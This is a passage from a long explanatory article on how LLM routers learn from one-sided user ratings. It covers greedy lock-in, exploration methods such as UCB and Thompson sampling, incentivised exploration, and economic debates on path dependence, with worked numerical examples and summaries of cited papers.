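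In practice, a router that reads the prompt can often keep both audiences. Shah and colleagues study a router that knows nothing about the user. They present this setting as a benchmark and expect most platforms to fall somewhere in between. They also note that audiences may eventually forget past successes, which would weaken the effect.

#### Paying users to try something else

On many services, people choose models themselves, and the operator can only encourage them to pick a particular one. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a platform that pays users to try particular options, for example with coupons. The platform first pays users to experiment until it is confident which option is best. It then pays them to use that option until the option has produced at least half of all satisfaction, after which the payments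 stop.

If popularity feeds back as a power α above 1, a temporary push is usually enough to keep a deserving option in the lead, because its own popularity then sustains it, just as popularity can entrench a lucky leader. Both the regret and the total payments grow only with ln T. But Zhou and colleagues prove that if feedback grows faster than any power of past success, no such scheme can keep both regret and payments growing more slowly than T.

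### Models that learn from the users they win

So far, only the models' audiences have changed. In the training loop, traffic also improves the models themselves, and some AI developers count on this. *Echo* (2026) describes a method for training AI agents on their users' corrections. It argues that a better agent attracts more users, whose data improves it further, and calls the result a "self-reinforcing Strategic Moat". This is a statement of strategy rather than a measurement, but researchers have measured gains from training on data from Arena.

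*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) simulates this loop with several small prediction programs. They all use the same learning algorithm, and each starts with a little random data. Users arrive one at a time and choose a program, and only that program learns from them. A setting controls how well-informed the users are. At zero, they choose at random. At the highest setting in the main experiments, they are about 3,000 times as likely to choose a program that predicts correctly for them as one that doesn't.

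No single predictor took over. When users were well informed, the population split among the predictors. Four neural networks learning to recognise five hand postures each became good at one or two and did badly on the rest. With eight networks predicting people's incomes, one specialised in men and another in women. These specialities arose from chance differences in the starting data, which made each predictor slightly better for some users, who then chose it and trained it further.

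The specialists became less accurate for the whole population than predictors that received the same amount of data from randomly chosen users. But users did better when well informed, because they could pick the right specialist. With a fixed number of users, users often experienced the highest accuracy with an intermediate number of predictors. On the hand-posture data, the best number for one type of algorithm was 16. Having fewer predictors gave users less choice, and having more left each predictor with too little data.

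A model might be able to escape its niche by buying data about other users. Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022), in *Competition over data*, tested this with 18 predictors that competed over 10,000 rounds and could each buy data from users they were uncertain about. Buying data made the predictors better on average. On the hand-posture data, their average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 46.4% when each could buy 400 data points.

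Yet in most cases users ended up with worse predictions. On one insurance dataset, the accuracy of the predictor that users chose fell from 87.5% to 81.4%. Buying data had made the predictors more alike, so when one was wrong about a user, the others were more likely to be wrong too.

Specialisation therefore helps as long as someone can match each request to the right model. If the models could have learned either speciality equally well, it doesn't matter to users which model got which by luck.

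Specialization becomes a problem when the models differed in potential. If A would have become the better coding model but B won the first programmers, B gets the coding data and A never reaches its potential. A specialized model also serves users poorly if its rival disappears or users start asking for different things. And a developer that wants to reach a wider audience needs data from the people who don't choose its model. An operator that controls all its models can reduce these problems by training each of them on everyone's conversations, but competing developers rarely have that option.

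### When traffic is an investment in the model that receives it

A leader's advantage from its data depends partly on whether rivals can use that data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes competition over two periods, where earlier use of a model makes it cheaper to achieve quality later. In one extension, the saving also applies if the business using the model switches to a new entrant. That makes switching more attractive and the incumbent's head start less valuable.

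*Expert Routing and Self-Preferencing on AI Platforms* (2026) applies a similar idea to routers. In the paper, a platform owns one model and can pay to use an outside model that gives better answers, especially to hard questions. The platform sends a request outside only if the improvement is worth more than the price plus any private benefit it gets from using its own model. The more requests the outside model receives in the first period, the better it is in the second.

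Suppose the outside model's advantage ranges from 0.1 on the easiest requests to 0.6 on the hardest, and the platform pays 0.4 per request. A neutral platform then sends out the hardest 40% of requests. If this experience raises the model's advantage by 0.04 on every request, the platform sends out 48% in the second period. If the platform also gets a private benefit of 0.1 from using its own model, the shares are only 20% and 24%. These figures hold the outside developer's price and initial investment fixed. In the full model, the developer responds to the platform's bias by investing less, which lowers quality further.

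According to the paper, even a neutral platform that pays only the outside model's running cost sends it too few requests. The platform considers how good each answer is today and ignores how much the model would improve by handling more requests.

The paper is about ownership, but its equations also show when a lucky start would matter. In the example, a model that by chance received ten extra percentage points of traffic in the first period would get only two extra points in the second, so most of its lead would fade. A chance lead would grow only if each extra point of traffic improved the model enough to bring in more than one extra point in the next period.

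## Why the better model may win anyway

A worse model that gets lucky keeps answering requests, and users keep rating its answers. Suppose again that model A satisfies 70% of users and model B satisfies 60%. B starts with 16 good ratings out of 20, while A's average is an accurate 70%, so a greedy router sends everything to B. But B's later ratings average only 60%. After about 20 more ratings, B's overall average falls to 70%, level with A's, and the router can choose A again. Even if only 3% of users leave ratings, this takes fewer than 700 requests.

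### Which mistakes last

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes the same asymmetry in people. They avoid whatever has disappointed them, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The paper calls this the "hot stove effect", after Denrell and March (2001).

This asymmetry is a flaw in learning, but it also limits the effect of luck. A good start for B can't cause a lasting mistake on its own, because B's average will settle at 60% and A's must also end up below that.

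With a little testing, a better model is unlikely to lose because of unlucky early ratings. A model that satisfies 70% of users has about an 11% chance of scoring below 60% in its first 20 ratings. With 100 ratings, the chance falls to about 1%.

These figures approximate the risk at the start and ignore later swings, which can raise or lower it. A might start at 65% and fall below 60% once the router begins to use it, or start at 55% and get another chance because B's average briefly drops even lower. The risk is far higher than an older argument for lock-in implied. Banihashem and colleagues note that this argument covered only the case where every early rating of the better model is bad. With 20 ratings, that would happen to A about once in 30 billion times.

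Smaller differences between models are harder to detect, but mistakes about them do less harm. If B satisfied 67% of users, A would score below that in about 22% of samples of 100 ratings, and the share of satisfied users would then be three percentage points lower. By the same approximation, a router that starts with 100 ratings of A loses less than one satisfied user per hundred on average, whatever B's satisfaction rate.

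If 3% of users leave ratings, collecting 100 ratings per model takes about 3,300 requests each, which a large service can easily supply. But a router that judges five models separately on ten kinds of request needs 100 ratings for each combination. That is 5,000 ratings, or about 170,000 requests, and some kinds of request may be rare.

The argument also applies only to the measurement loop. In the other two loops, B's satisfaction rate can rise with use, so the traffic B receives may eventually raise that rate enough to justify B's lead.

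### How varied requests replace experiments

A router that chooses a model based on the prompt doesn't have to pick a single winner. If model A looks better for code and model B for letters, both keep collecting ratings without deliberate experimentation.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, work out when this is enough. In their model, a list of numbers x describes each request, and each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with its own unknown weights. The greedy learner estimates the weights from past results and picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

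Suppose each request has a formality score x, and requests are spread evenly from −1 (very informal) to +1 (very formal). Each model's satisfaction rate is a common baseline plus x times the model's weight. The router sends requests with scores above zero to the model with the higher estimated weight and those with scores below zero to the other. Each model therefore answers half of the requests even if the router has ranked the weights in the wrong order, and the router soon uses the resulting ratings to correct the mistake.

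The general condition is called covariate diversity. It requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1(x·u ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀.

The vector u is the difference between the two models' estimated weights, and 1(x·u ≥ 0) equals one for requests where the first model looks at least as good and zero for the rest. Whatever the router's current estimates, each model must look best on requests that are common and varied enough to reveal all of its weights. Under this condition, with two models, a greedy router's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests, and no algorithm can make it grow more slowly.

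But the condition rules out a constant term in the formula, which would give a model the same advantage on every request. With such a term, the router could estimate that A is ten points worse on every request, and A would then never look best. So the theorem suits models with different strengths much better than models that differ in overall quality, like the 70% and 60% models above.

When the condition fails, or there are more than two options, Bastani and colleagues show that greedy learning still works with some probability. Their lower bound on that probability rises with more initial samples, less noise, fewer options and wider gaps between good and bad options, all of which make "dropping a good arm" less likely. They also propose a learner that stays greedy until its data show that some option isn't getting varied enough requests, then starts to explore.

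Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, show that slight variety in the requests can be enough. They let an adversary choose the least helpful requests, then add a small random disturbance to each. The result depends on whether the options share a formula.

If the same weights apply to every option, greedy learning needs no initial data. A router would fit this case if it predicted satisfaction from features such as a model's size, price and test scores on similar prompts. Every rating would then improve its predictions for all the models. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of √(Td)/σ², where T is the number of requests, d is the number of features and σ is the size of the disturbance.

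If each option has its own weights, the learner first needs some results from every option. Without enough of them, in some cases the probability that its regret grows linearly doesn't shrink over time. The number of results it needs depends on the problem but not on how long the router will run.

These initial results matter because a model must look best at something before the router sends it more traffic. Suppose A satisfies 80% of users who ask about spreadsheets and B satisfies 60%. In samples of 20 spreadsheet ratings, A scores below 60% about 1% of the time. With this 20-point gap, 20 ratings are about as unlikely to mislead the router as 100 were with a ten-point gap. The router will probably keep sending A spreadsheet questions, and the ratings can also improve the router's predictions for A on related requests.

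Tests on real data are encouraging but mixed. Bastani and colleagues report that Bietti and others compared algorithms on 524 public datasets, and that the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of them. Slivkins and colleagues note that large experiments found exploration necessary in some settings but not in others. Their theory suggests that, to work well, greedy learning needs both varied requests and a formula with a fixed set of weights. If the learner assumes only that similar requests get similar results, it can get stuck on a worse option in almost every version of the problem. A router built on a neural network probably falls between these two cases.

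Slivkins and colleagues also prove that greedy learning succeeds only on problems easy enough for almost any sensible algorithm to succeed. These results show that exploration is sometimes unnecessary, but an operator who can't tell whether its problem is easy has little reason to prefer a greedy router.

### When there are many good models

A greedy router can also do well when many of the models are good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average. The learner drops many good options after unlucky results, but if there are enough good options, it is likely to keep at least one.

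According to one of the paper's lemmas, a model that satisfies at least 90% of users has at least a 20% chance of keeping its average above 80%, however long it runs. With ten such models, the chance that all of their averages fall to 80% at some point is at most about 10%, and with twenty it is at most about 1%.

For good-or-bad ratings, regret is then on the order of k or T/k, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. Trying every option once adds at most k. The surviving option is worse than the best by roughly 1/k per request, which adds roughly T/k over T requests. Total regret is lowest when k is about √T, where it nearly matches the lowest regret any algorithm can achieve.

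For a million requests, √T is 1,000, far more than the number of models in a typical router. The theorem itself requires about 400 options for that many requests, if their satisfaction rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In one of the paper's simulations, with 8,000 requests each described by two numbers, greedy learning did much worse with 8 options than with 300. An operator might have hundreds of options if it counts every combination of model, instructions and settings separately, but not if it just chooses among five models.

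Even where the theorem applies, the best model may not win. The winner will be nearly as good, so users lose little, but a developer whose equally good model had a bad first day could still lose all its traffic.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) also finds that greedy methods are highly competitive when there are many options, and recommends them for many practical problems.

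### Would someone profit from fixing the mistake?

Economists argue more generally that mistakes tend not to last, because when people use a worse option than one that exists, somebody can make money by correcting the mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, who distinguish three degrees of path dependence, use this argument to criticise the literature on the subject.

| Degree | What happens | Example with a router |
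|---|---|---|
| First | Early events have lasting effects but do no harm | One of two equally good models keeps the traffic |
| Second | People regret a choice that was sensible given what anyone knew | Careful tests favoured a model that later proved worse |
| Third | People make an error that they could have avoided or could now profitably fix | Good evidence favours one model, but the operator keeps using another |

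Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure, and they argue that it occurs only under very restrictive conditions. Somebody must know which option is better and still pass up the profit from choosing it, while everyone else considers only what they would get from adopting each option today. Otherwise, an investor could buy the neglected technology cheaply, persuade people to use it and keep part of the gain.

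They object to Arthur's example because the losing technology's owner could sell below cost at first. If 100 people adopted the same technology one after another, its total value to them would be 1,885 for the loser and 1,495 for the winner, so the loser's owner could afford bigger discounts.

Their main historical case is the contest between Sony's Betamax and the VHS format. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax could then. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, so Sony's large early lead did not protect a product that buyers liked less.

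But buyers could learn about VHS's longer recording time from an advertisement, without owning a machine or waiting for others to try one. A model's satisfaction rate is much harder to know in advance, so the VHS case is weak evidence about what happens when people can learn a product's quality only through use.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that Liebowitz and Margolis have ruled out the problem by definition. They count an error as serious only if people would gain from fixing it after paying every cost of doing so. Rational people would already have fixed such an error, so examples are, in David's words, "as scarce as hens’ teeth".

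David and Arthur use "lock-in" differently, to mean a state, good or bad, that a system can't leave without an outside shock. A greedy router stuck on the worse model is a clear example, because each new rating of that model leaves its average above the other model's.

David adds that the cost of fixing an error is part of the harm it does. Companies spent heavily on adapting old software for the year 2000, and economists counted this as productive investment, although some of it was a delayed cost of earlier choices. Eventual change also doesn't prove that there was no lock-in. From the 1950s, microwave transmission undermined the established regulation of American telecommunications, but David's definition of lock-in allows for outside shocks of this kind.

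David's accounting better reflects what matters to a router's users. Suppose an operator discovers after a million requests that A was better than B all along. The operator can switch to A very easily, but B has already left about 100,000 more users dissatisfied than A would have.

Still, unlike buyers of video recorders, an operator doesn't have to persuade thousands of people to change together, and better service later can make up for what it loses by testing today. If 100 ratings of each model would have revealed the difference, staying with the worse model was an avoidable error even by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

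Their argument is therefore only as strong as its prediction that competent operators will test. An operator with a greedy router sees no sign that anything is wrong, so it must suspect a mistake before it can profit from fixing one. The operator may also profit more from a model that users like less, for instance if it owns that model or if that model costs less to run.

### Cheap switching, benchmarks and new releases

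David's early articles list three conditions for path dependence, according to the EH.net article *Path Dependence*. The parts of a system must depend on one another, a common technique must become more valuable as more people use it, and investments must be hard to reverse. Railways meet all three, because a line with its own gauge can't exchange trains with its neighbours and relaying track is expensive.

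AI models fit the pattern of lock-in less well than railway gauges do. Companies adapt their instructions and tools to particular models, and models can improve with use, but an operator can often redirect requests from one model to another by changing a setting. Mistakes should therefore be much easier to correct once someone notices them.

Easy switching does less to help people notice which model is better. A user who can move freely between two assistants might try each ten times. If one satisfies 70% of requests and the other 60%, the worse one will do at least as well about 40% of the time. Many such users could find the better assistant together if they shared their results and kept experimenting. Banihashem and colleagues give a simple case where this works. If each option always gives the same result, and each user has two attempts and needs only the better result, the first user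 tries both options and everyone afterwards knows which is better. Their main finding, however, is that users can stop experimenting too early when results vary and each attempt takes a little effort.

Switching can also keep the router from detecting the problem. Users who don't know which model wrote an answer can't ask for a different one, so they may leave the service. The router then gets no more ratings from the people it served worst.

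Outside benchmarks have the same strengths and limits as an operator's own pre-launch tests, but they keep appearing while the router is in use. If a model the router rarely picks ranks near the top of several benchmarks, the operator has good reason to try it again. However, these results won't affect a greedy router that learns only from its own users unless someone adds them to its records.

New releases limit how long a routing mistake can last. A new version can start with a clean record, so its predecessor's unlucky start needn't count against it. If every release gets 20 ratings and has an independent 11% risk of a misleading start, the chance that a better model is unlucky three times in a row is only about 1 in 700.

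Releasing a new version helps only if the router tries it. Taberner-Miller's router does this by sending every new model 20 requests. A router that treats the new version as the same model may carry over the old version's ratings.

When releases reset the contest, they spread the loss across all routers but don't reduce the average. If models never changed, about 11% of routers would be stuck on the worse model permanently. If every release brings a new contest between a model that satisfies 70% of users and one that satisfies 60%, each router will be stuck on the worse model about 11% of the time. The average loss in both cases is about one satisfied user per hundred.

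They also leave operators less time to benefit from testing, because what an operator learns about a model becomes much less useful when a new version replaces it. This favours greedy routers. Jedor and Louëdec find that the relative disadvantage of these routers is smaller over shorter periods.

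## How exploration can prevent lock-in, and what it costs

The third view is that lock-in depends on how the router explores. A greedy router leaves a better model unused because it stops collecting evidence about it. If the router keeps sending every model a few requests, it should eventually correct such a mistake, at least in the measurement loop. But some users will then get answers from a model that looks worse and often is worse, so the operator has to decide how many such answers to accept.

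### Three ways to explore

Suppose model A satisfies 70% of users, model B satisfies 60%, and every user leaves a rating. A's first 10 ratings include only 4 good ones; it had about a 5% chance of getting 4 or fewer. B has 60 good ratings out of 100. A greedy router would now send every request to B.

The simplest alternative, epsilon-greedy, picks a model at random for a fixed share of requests and uses the model with the highest average rating for the rest. If the share is 5%, A gets 2.5% of requests. Its new ratings average 70%, so its overall average reaches 60%, matching B's, after about 20 new ratings, or about 800 requests in total. Once A pulls ahead, it gets 97.5% of the traffic, and B gets the other 2.5% for as long as the router runs.

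The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm doesn't reserve a fixed share of requests for exploration. It adds a bonus of √(γ ln t / n) to each model's average rating, where t is the total number of ratings and n is the number for that model. If A has 10 ratings, B has 100, and γ = 2, A's score is 0.40 + 0.97 = 1.37 and B's is 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91, so the router switches to A immediately. Even if A's ratings kept averaging 40%, A would get about 27 more requests before B's score was higher again. A's true satisfaction rate is 70%, so its average can recover during those requests.

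Thompson sampling uses chance more selectively. The router keeps a probability distribution over each model's possible satisfaction rates, based on that model's ratings. For each request, it draws one rate from each distribution and picks the model with the higher draw. If all rates were equally likely at the start, A's distribution is now broad with a mean of about 42%, while B's is narrow with a mean of about 60%. A gets the higher draw, and therefore the request, about 11% of the time. That share grows as A's record improves. If A had 70 good ratings out of 100 and B still had 60 out of 100, A would get about 93% of requests.

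Once the router has ranked the models correctly, further exploration only lowers satisfaction, and the methods differ in how quickly they cut back. If 5% of users leave ratings, epsilon-greedy sends B 25,000 of the first million requests, and UCB with γ = 2 sends it roughly 29,000. Over the first ten million requests, epsilon-greedy sends B 250,000 and UCB sends it about 46,000. UCB cuts back because its bonus for B grows only with the logarithm of the number of ratings.

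These methods deal with wrong estimates, but if early routing has changed who uses the service, the operator needs something like Balanced Exploration, which keeps the models' audiences equal during the trial.

### What a simple policy costs

An operator could assign 5% of requests at random between two models and send the rest to the favourite. The less-used model would then answer 25 of every 1,000 requests. If 5% of users leave ratings, it would receive an average of 1.25 ratings per 1,000 requests, so collecting 400 would take 320,000 requests. That would take about eight hours for a service with a million requests a day and about a month for one with 10,000. With 500 a day it would take almost two years, and both models would probably be obsolete by then.

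If the neglected model's satisfaction rate is ten percentage points lower, this policy loses 2.5 satisfied users per 1,000 requests, or 800 over the whole trial. If the rate is ten points higher, the policy gains 2.5 per 1,000 even before the router makes that model its default. Sending all traffic to the better model then raises the gain to 100 per 1,000.

The trial is therefore worthwhile even if the operator is fairly confident in its favourite. Suppose the service expects another million requests after the trial, and the neglected model is either ten points better or ten points worse. The trial's expected gain exceeds its expected loss if the neglected model has more than about a 0.8% chance of being better.

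With 400 ratings, an average is usually within about 4.5 points of the true rate. That is plenty to detect a ten-point difference and usually enough to detect a five-point one. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 25 times as many ratings, or 10,000, which requires eight million requests. An operator that ranks models separately for ten equally common kinds of request needs ten times as many requests to detect a difference of any given size.

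Exploration can also lose more satisfied users than the lock-in it prevents. A greedy router that starts with 20 ratings of the better model has about an 11% chance of getting stuck on the worse one, and loses an average of 11,000 satisfied users per million requests. Exploring on 5% of requests indefinitely loses about 2,500 once the router ranks the models correctly, so it is much better in this case. But if the greedy router starts with 100 ratings, its risk is about 1% and its average loss is only 1,000. If the models' quality doesn't change, it makes sense to explore heavily at first and then cut back.

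### Routers built for one-sided feedback

Several recent routers learn only from feedback on the model that answered. Video platforms have tried exploration on live users, but the published tests of these routers all rely on benchmarks or simulated satisfaction. Typically, researchers record how every model scores on each question, then replay the questions and show the router only the score of the model it picks. This tests whether a router can learn from such limited feedback, but not whether real users would leave usable ratings or put up with exploration.

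#### Exploring at random

SLARouter, by Woisetschläger and colleagues, explores on request t with probability

min(1, c / t^(1/4)),

where c is 0.1 in the main experiments. The probability is 1% at the 10,000th request and about 0.3% at the millionth. When SLARouter explores, it gives every model the same chance. Otherwise it weighs each model's cost against its predicted chance of satisfying the user, and it gives satisfaction more weight if recent results have fallen short of a target.

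The predictor trains only on explored requests, which prevents the router's own choices from distorting the training data. But the formula produces only about 4,200 explored requests in the first million. If users rate 5% of requests, each of four models gets about 53 ratings on average that can be used for training. The other 49,800 or so ratings help the router track whether it is meeting its target but don't improve its predictions.

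Woisetschläger and colleagues tested SLARouter on 11 benchmarks with four models and simulated feedback on 20% of requests. SLARouter met its satisfaction target on every benchmark. Two other methods that also met the targets used 1.25 and 2.2 times as much energy as SLARouter, counting the energy used to train them beforehand. But always using the second-largest model would have satisfied slightly more users on average than SLARouter did, with slightly less energy, and would have missed the target on only one benchmark. An operator that already had good test results for the models might not have needed the router.

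BaRP, the router that Wei and colleagues described in 2025, does all its exploring before launch. Its training rewards it for good, cheap answers, plus a small bonus for entropy:

H = −Σ p_a ln p_a,

where p_a is the probability of picking model a. Entropy is highest when all the models are equally likely, so the bonus discourages the router from settling on one model too soon. BaRP averaged 73.6% on five kinds of task similar to those in its training data, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model. On three unfamiliar tasks it averaged 66.1%, against 64.5%.

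Training went through the same prompts 100 times, and the router could draw a different model for a prompt on each pass. A live service can normally try only one model per request, so learning from real users would probably be much harder.

Bao and colleagues' comparison of exploration methods suggests that simple methods can do as well as sophisticated ones. Among the routers that started without information, adding random picks to UCB raised its score from 69.8 to 70.7. Making UCB first try every model a minimum number of times had the same effect and gave the most consistent results. The differences are small, and each average covers only three runs. The router that nearly settled on two models used Thompson sampling, scored 70.0 and sent 73% of requests to one model.

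OrcaRouter can keep learning during use or run in a frozen mode, where it neither learns nor explores. Its public leaderboard score comes from the frozen mode, so the score is evidence for careful preparation but not for the router's ability to correct its low estimate of an underrated model during use.

#### Exploring through optimism

Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, build a router that looks for the cheapest way to satisfy a target share of requests. For each request, it picks the model with the lowest value of

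cost − λ × optimistic satisfaction estimate.

The estimate includes a UCB-style bonus for uncertainty. The weight λ starts at zero, rises when a user is dissatisfied and falls when a user is satisfied.

Suppose B costs 0.2 and A costs 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the router has tested both thoroughly and estimates their satisfaction rates at 60% for B and 70% for A, it picks A only when λ exceeds 3. If it has barely tested A, A's optimistic estimate might be 90%, and then λ has to exceed only 1. Uncertainty about A therefore leads the router to try it sooner. But if the target is only 55%, B can meet it alone, so λ will usually stay low and the router may never test A. That outcome meets the router's target at a lower cost, but the traffic stays with the model that users find less satisfying.

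The paper proves that, over a long enough run, the router meets its target with high probability, and its extra cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests. The proof assumes the operator has a fallback model whose satisfaction rate is known and above the target. In simulations with a target of 80%, the router met it in almost every trial. Two other versions, one without λ and one without a safety margin above the target, almost never did.

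In another simulation, Anjarlekar and colleagues found that learning each user's preferences separately reduced costs for three users. But personal routers would need a lot of feedback from each person. If a user rates 5% of answers, collecting 400 ratings of even one model takes 8,000 requests.

The router can also try another model when a user is dissatisfied. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which the router chooses again after each unsatisfactory answer, with that answer added to the prompt. The router uses UCB at every step, and the paper proves that its regret grows more slowly than the number of requests. Regret here compares each choice with the best model for the current prompt, not with the best possible sequence of models.

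If the router tries a neglected model only after the favourite has failed, the user loses little, because they need another answer anyway. But the neglected model then gets unusually hard requests. Suppose A is the neglected model and B the favourite, and half of all requests are easy. Both models satisfy 90% of users on easy requests, while A satisfies 50% and B 30% on hard ones, so their overall rates are 70% and 60%. If each model's chance of success depends only on whether the request is easy or hard, A will satisfy just 55% of the users whom B has failed. A router that compared this with B's overall 60% would wrongly rank A below B. Poon and colleagues' router can correct for differences in difficulty only to the extent that its representation of the prompt captures them.

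#### Learning more from each test

An operator can also pay people or an AI judge to rate answers. The 2026 paper on limited feedback by Wei and colleagues describes how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. Their router picks models by UCB. Each time a model has answered a certain number of requests, the router requests a rating for one of that model's past answers. It chooses the answer whose rating would most reduce its uncertainty about the model, usually one to a prompt unlike those it already has ratings for.

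In a replay of 60,000 requests with six models, cumulative regret was 3,583 with a budget of 1,000 ratings, compared with 3,790 for a router that could get ratings only on the current answer. With 20,000 ratings, the figures were 1,568 and 2,091. Having all six models rated on 1,000 chosen prompts cut regret further, to 673, with only 6,000 ratings.

A live service could hide the five extra answers to each of those prompts from users, so the test wouldn't give anyone a worse answer, but the operator would have to pay for the extra answers and ratings. This is an attractive way to avoid lock-in if the judges' opinions match the users', but collecting more ratings won't help if the judges share a prejudice against a model that users would like.

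*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of these extra ratings with predictions. When one model answers, software trained on earlier results predicts how several similar models would have done. If the predictions are accurate and cover m other models, the main term in the regret bound shrinks by a factor of √(m + 1), or about 2.2 for four other models.

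Inaccurate predictions add a second term that can outweigh the benefit. A more cautious version therefore also runs an ordinary bandit router and gives more weight to whichever router has been doing better. The analysis of the faster version assumes that every model keeps at least a small, fixed chance of selection, so although predictions can make exploration more efficient, the guarantee still depends on some real tests of every model.

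### Models that arrive late

If exploration fades over time, a model that joins the service late gets fewer tests than one that was there from the start. SLARouter's schedule is a fairly mild case. If it has five models and 5% of users leave ratings, each original model gets its first 20 ratings from exploration within about 370,000 requests. A model that replaces one of them at the millionth request needs about 680,000 requests to get as many, and one that arrives at the hundred-millionth needs about two million. A router that tests only at the start and then commits to a winner would never try the newcomer. The operator could prevent this disadvantage for late arrivals by restarting the schedule for each new model.

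In theory, UCB has the opposite problem. Once the router has collected a million ratings, a newcomer's bonus is so large that the newcomer could get 55 bad ratings in a row and still outscore a favourite that satisfies 70% of users. If 5% of users leave ratings, about 1,100 people would use the newcomer before the router switched back to the favourite. Operators can avoid this by making the bonus smaller. Taberner-Miller's router multiplies the bonus by only 0.01, which is why it has to send each newcomer 20 unconditional requests.

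After those 20 requests, the router adopted a good, cheap newcomer within about 142 requests. The newcomer's eventual share was about 4% to 10%, depending on the budget. The router rejected a cheap but bad newcomer in every trial, so the unconditional requests let the router test new models without guaranteeing them further traffic.

With human ratings, the trial would have to be longer. If 5% of users left ratings, the router would need about 400 requests to collect 20 ratings, which most services could still manage. If the newcomer were ten points worse than the favourite, the trial would leave about 40 more users dissatisfied.

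### When quality changes

The case for cutting back on exploration depends on each model's quality staying fixed. If a neglected model can improve, the router has to keep testing it to detect the change, and a long history of ratings delays detection. Under the simple 5% policy, if a model with 400 ratings averaging 50% starts to satisfy 70% of users, it takes another 320,000 requests for its average to reach 60%.

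Taberner-Miller's router multiplies the weight of old results by 0.997 with each new request, so a result loses half its influence after about 230 requests. The router also increases the uncertainty bonus of a model it hasn't used recently, up to about 14 times the normal amount.

This is harder with human ratings. At that rate of discounting, the router's records hold the equivalent of about 333 requests. If 5% of users leave ratings, that is about 17 ratings for all the models together, so luck would regularly change the ranking. Discounting 20 times more slowly would bring the total back up to about 333 ratings, but the router would take about 20 times as many requests to detect a change.

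Discounting old results can also be expensive, because it increases the router's uncertainty about models it rarely uses, including costly ones. Taberner-Miller tested a version that used discounting but had no automatic budget control. With a tight budget, it spent 2.6 times its limit under normal prices and 5.5 times its limit after a temporary price cut on the most expensive model had ended. The full router stayed within about 4% of the limit.

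Another approach is to look for changes in a model's quality directly. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes TI-UCB, which allows quality to change and uses a change detector to find when a model's results level off. Such a detector still needs recent results from the model it monitors, so it doesn't replace exploration.

### When users don't want to take part

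A router can test a neglected model without asking the user. But users may be able to choose a model by hand, or may leave if the answers get worse. The service could pay people to try the neglected model, as in the scheme by Zhou and colleagues, or it may be able to persuade them without payment.

*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) traces research on this problem, known as incentivised exploration, to a 2014 paper by Kremer, Mansour and Perry. In that setting, a planner sees the results of earlier choices and recommends an option to each new user, who sees only the recommendation. Users follow it because it might reflect good results they can't see, so the planner can include some experiments among the recommendations.

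For example, suppose users think there is a two-thirds chance that an established model satisfies 70% of users and a one-third chance that it satisfies only 40%. On average, they expect it to satisfy 60%. They expect a newcomer to satisfy 55%, so left to themselves they would all choose the established model.

The service knows from earlier ratings which of the two rates is correct. If the established model satisfies 40%, the service recommends the newcomer to everyone. If it satisfies 70%, the service recommends the newcomer to a fraction x of users as an experiment. A user who receives that recommendation can't tell which case applies, and now expects the established model to satisfy

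(40 + 140x) / (1 + 2x) per cent of users.

This is at most 55% when x is at most one-half. The service can therefore send up to half of its users to the newcomer when the established model is good and still give each of them a sensible reason to follow the recommendation, though a real trial would need far fewer users.

The method depends on users not seeing the ratings. If they knew that the established model satisfied 70%, none of them would volunteer. It also fails if users are certain that the established model satisfies at least 60%, because then no hidden rating could make the newcomer look better. Following recommendations is reasonable on average, but the users in the experiment can be expected to get worse answers than the service could have given them. Many routers already work similarly, testing models without telling users which requests are tests.

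### When a competitor doesn't explore

A service that explores may also lose users to one that doesn't. Slivkins describes a possible "death spiral" in which exploration makes the service worse in the short term, some users leave, and the service then has less data to learn from than its rival.

Aridor and colleagues simulate this with two firms, each learning which of the same ten options satisfies users best. The firms could be two AI assistants with the same ten models. Both firms get some practice rounds before the competition starts. Then each of 2,000 users picks the firm with the higher average over its latest 100 ratings, and only that firm learns from the result. The table shows the average market share of a firm that uses Thompson sampling when it competes against one that uses a greedy algorithm.

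| Practice rounds | Many very good and very bad options | Satisfaction rates spread evenly from 25% to 75% | One option at 70%, the rest at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 44% | 68% |
| 250 | 72% | 52% | 62% |
| 500 | 75% | 58% | 65% |

Exploration puts a firm with little practice at a disadvantage when some options are very bad, because the firm has to try them on users who can leave immediately. In the first column with 20 practice rounds, one firm got every user from the start in at least half of the simulations. When no option is much worse than the others, exploration does little harm, and the firm that explores wins even with little practice.

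The greedy firm's success can therefore harm users. It may attract every user before its rival finds the best option, then stay with a mediocre one. Adding more greedy firms didn't solve this and tended to lower average satisfaction slightly.

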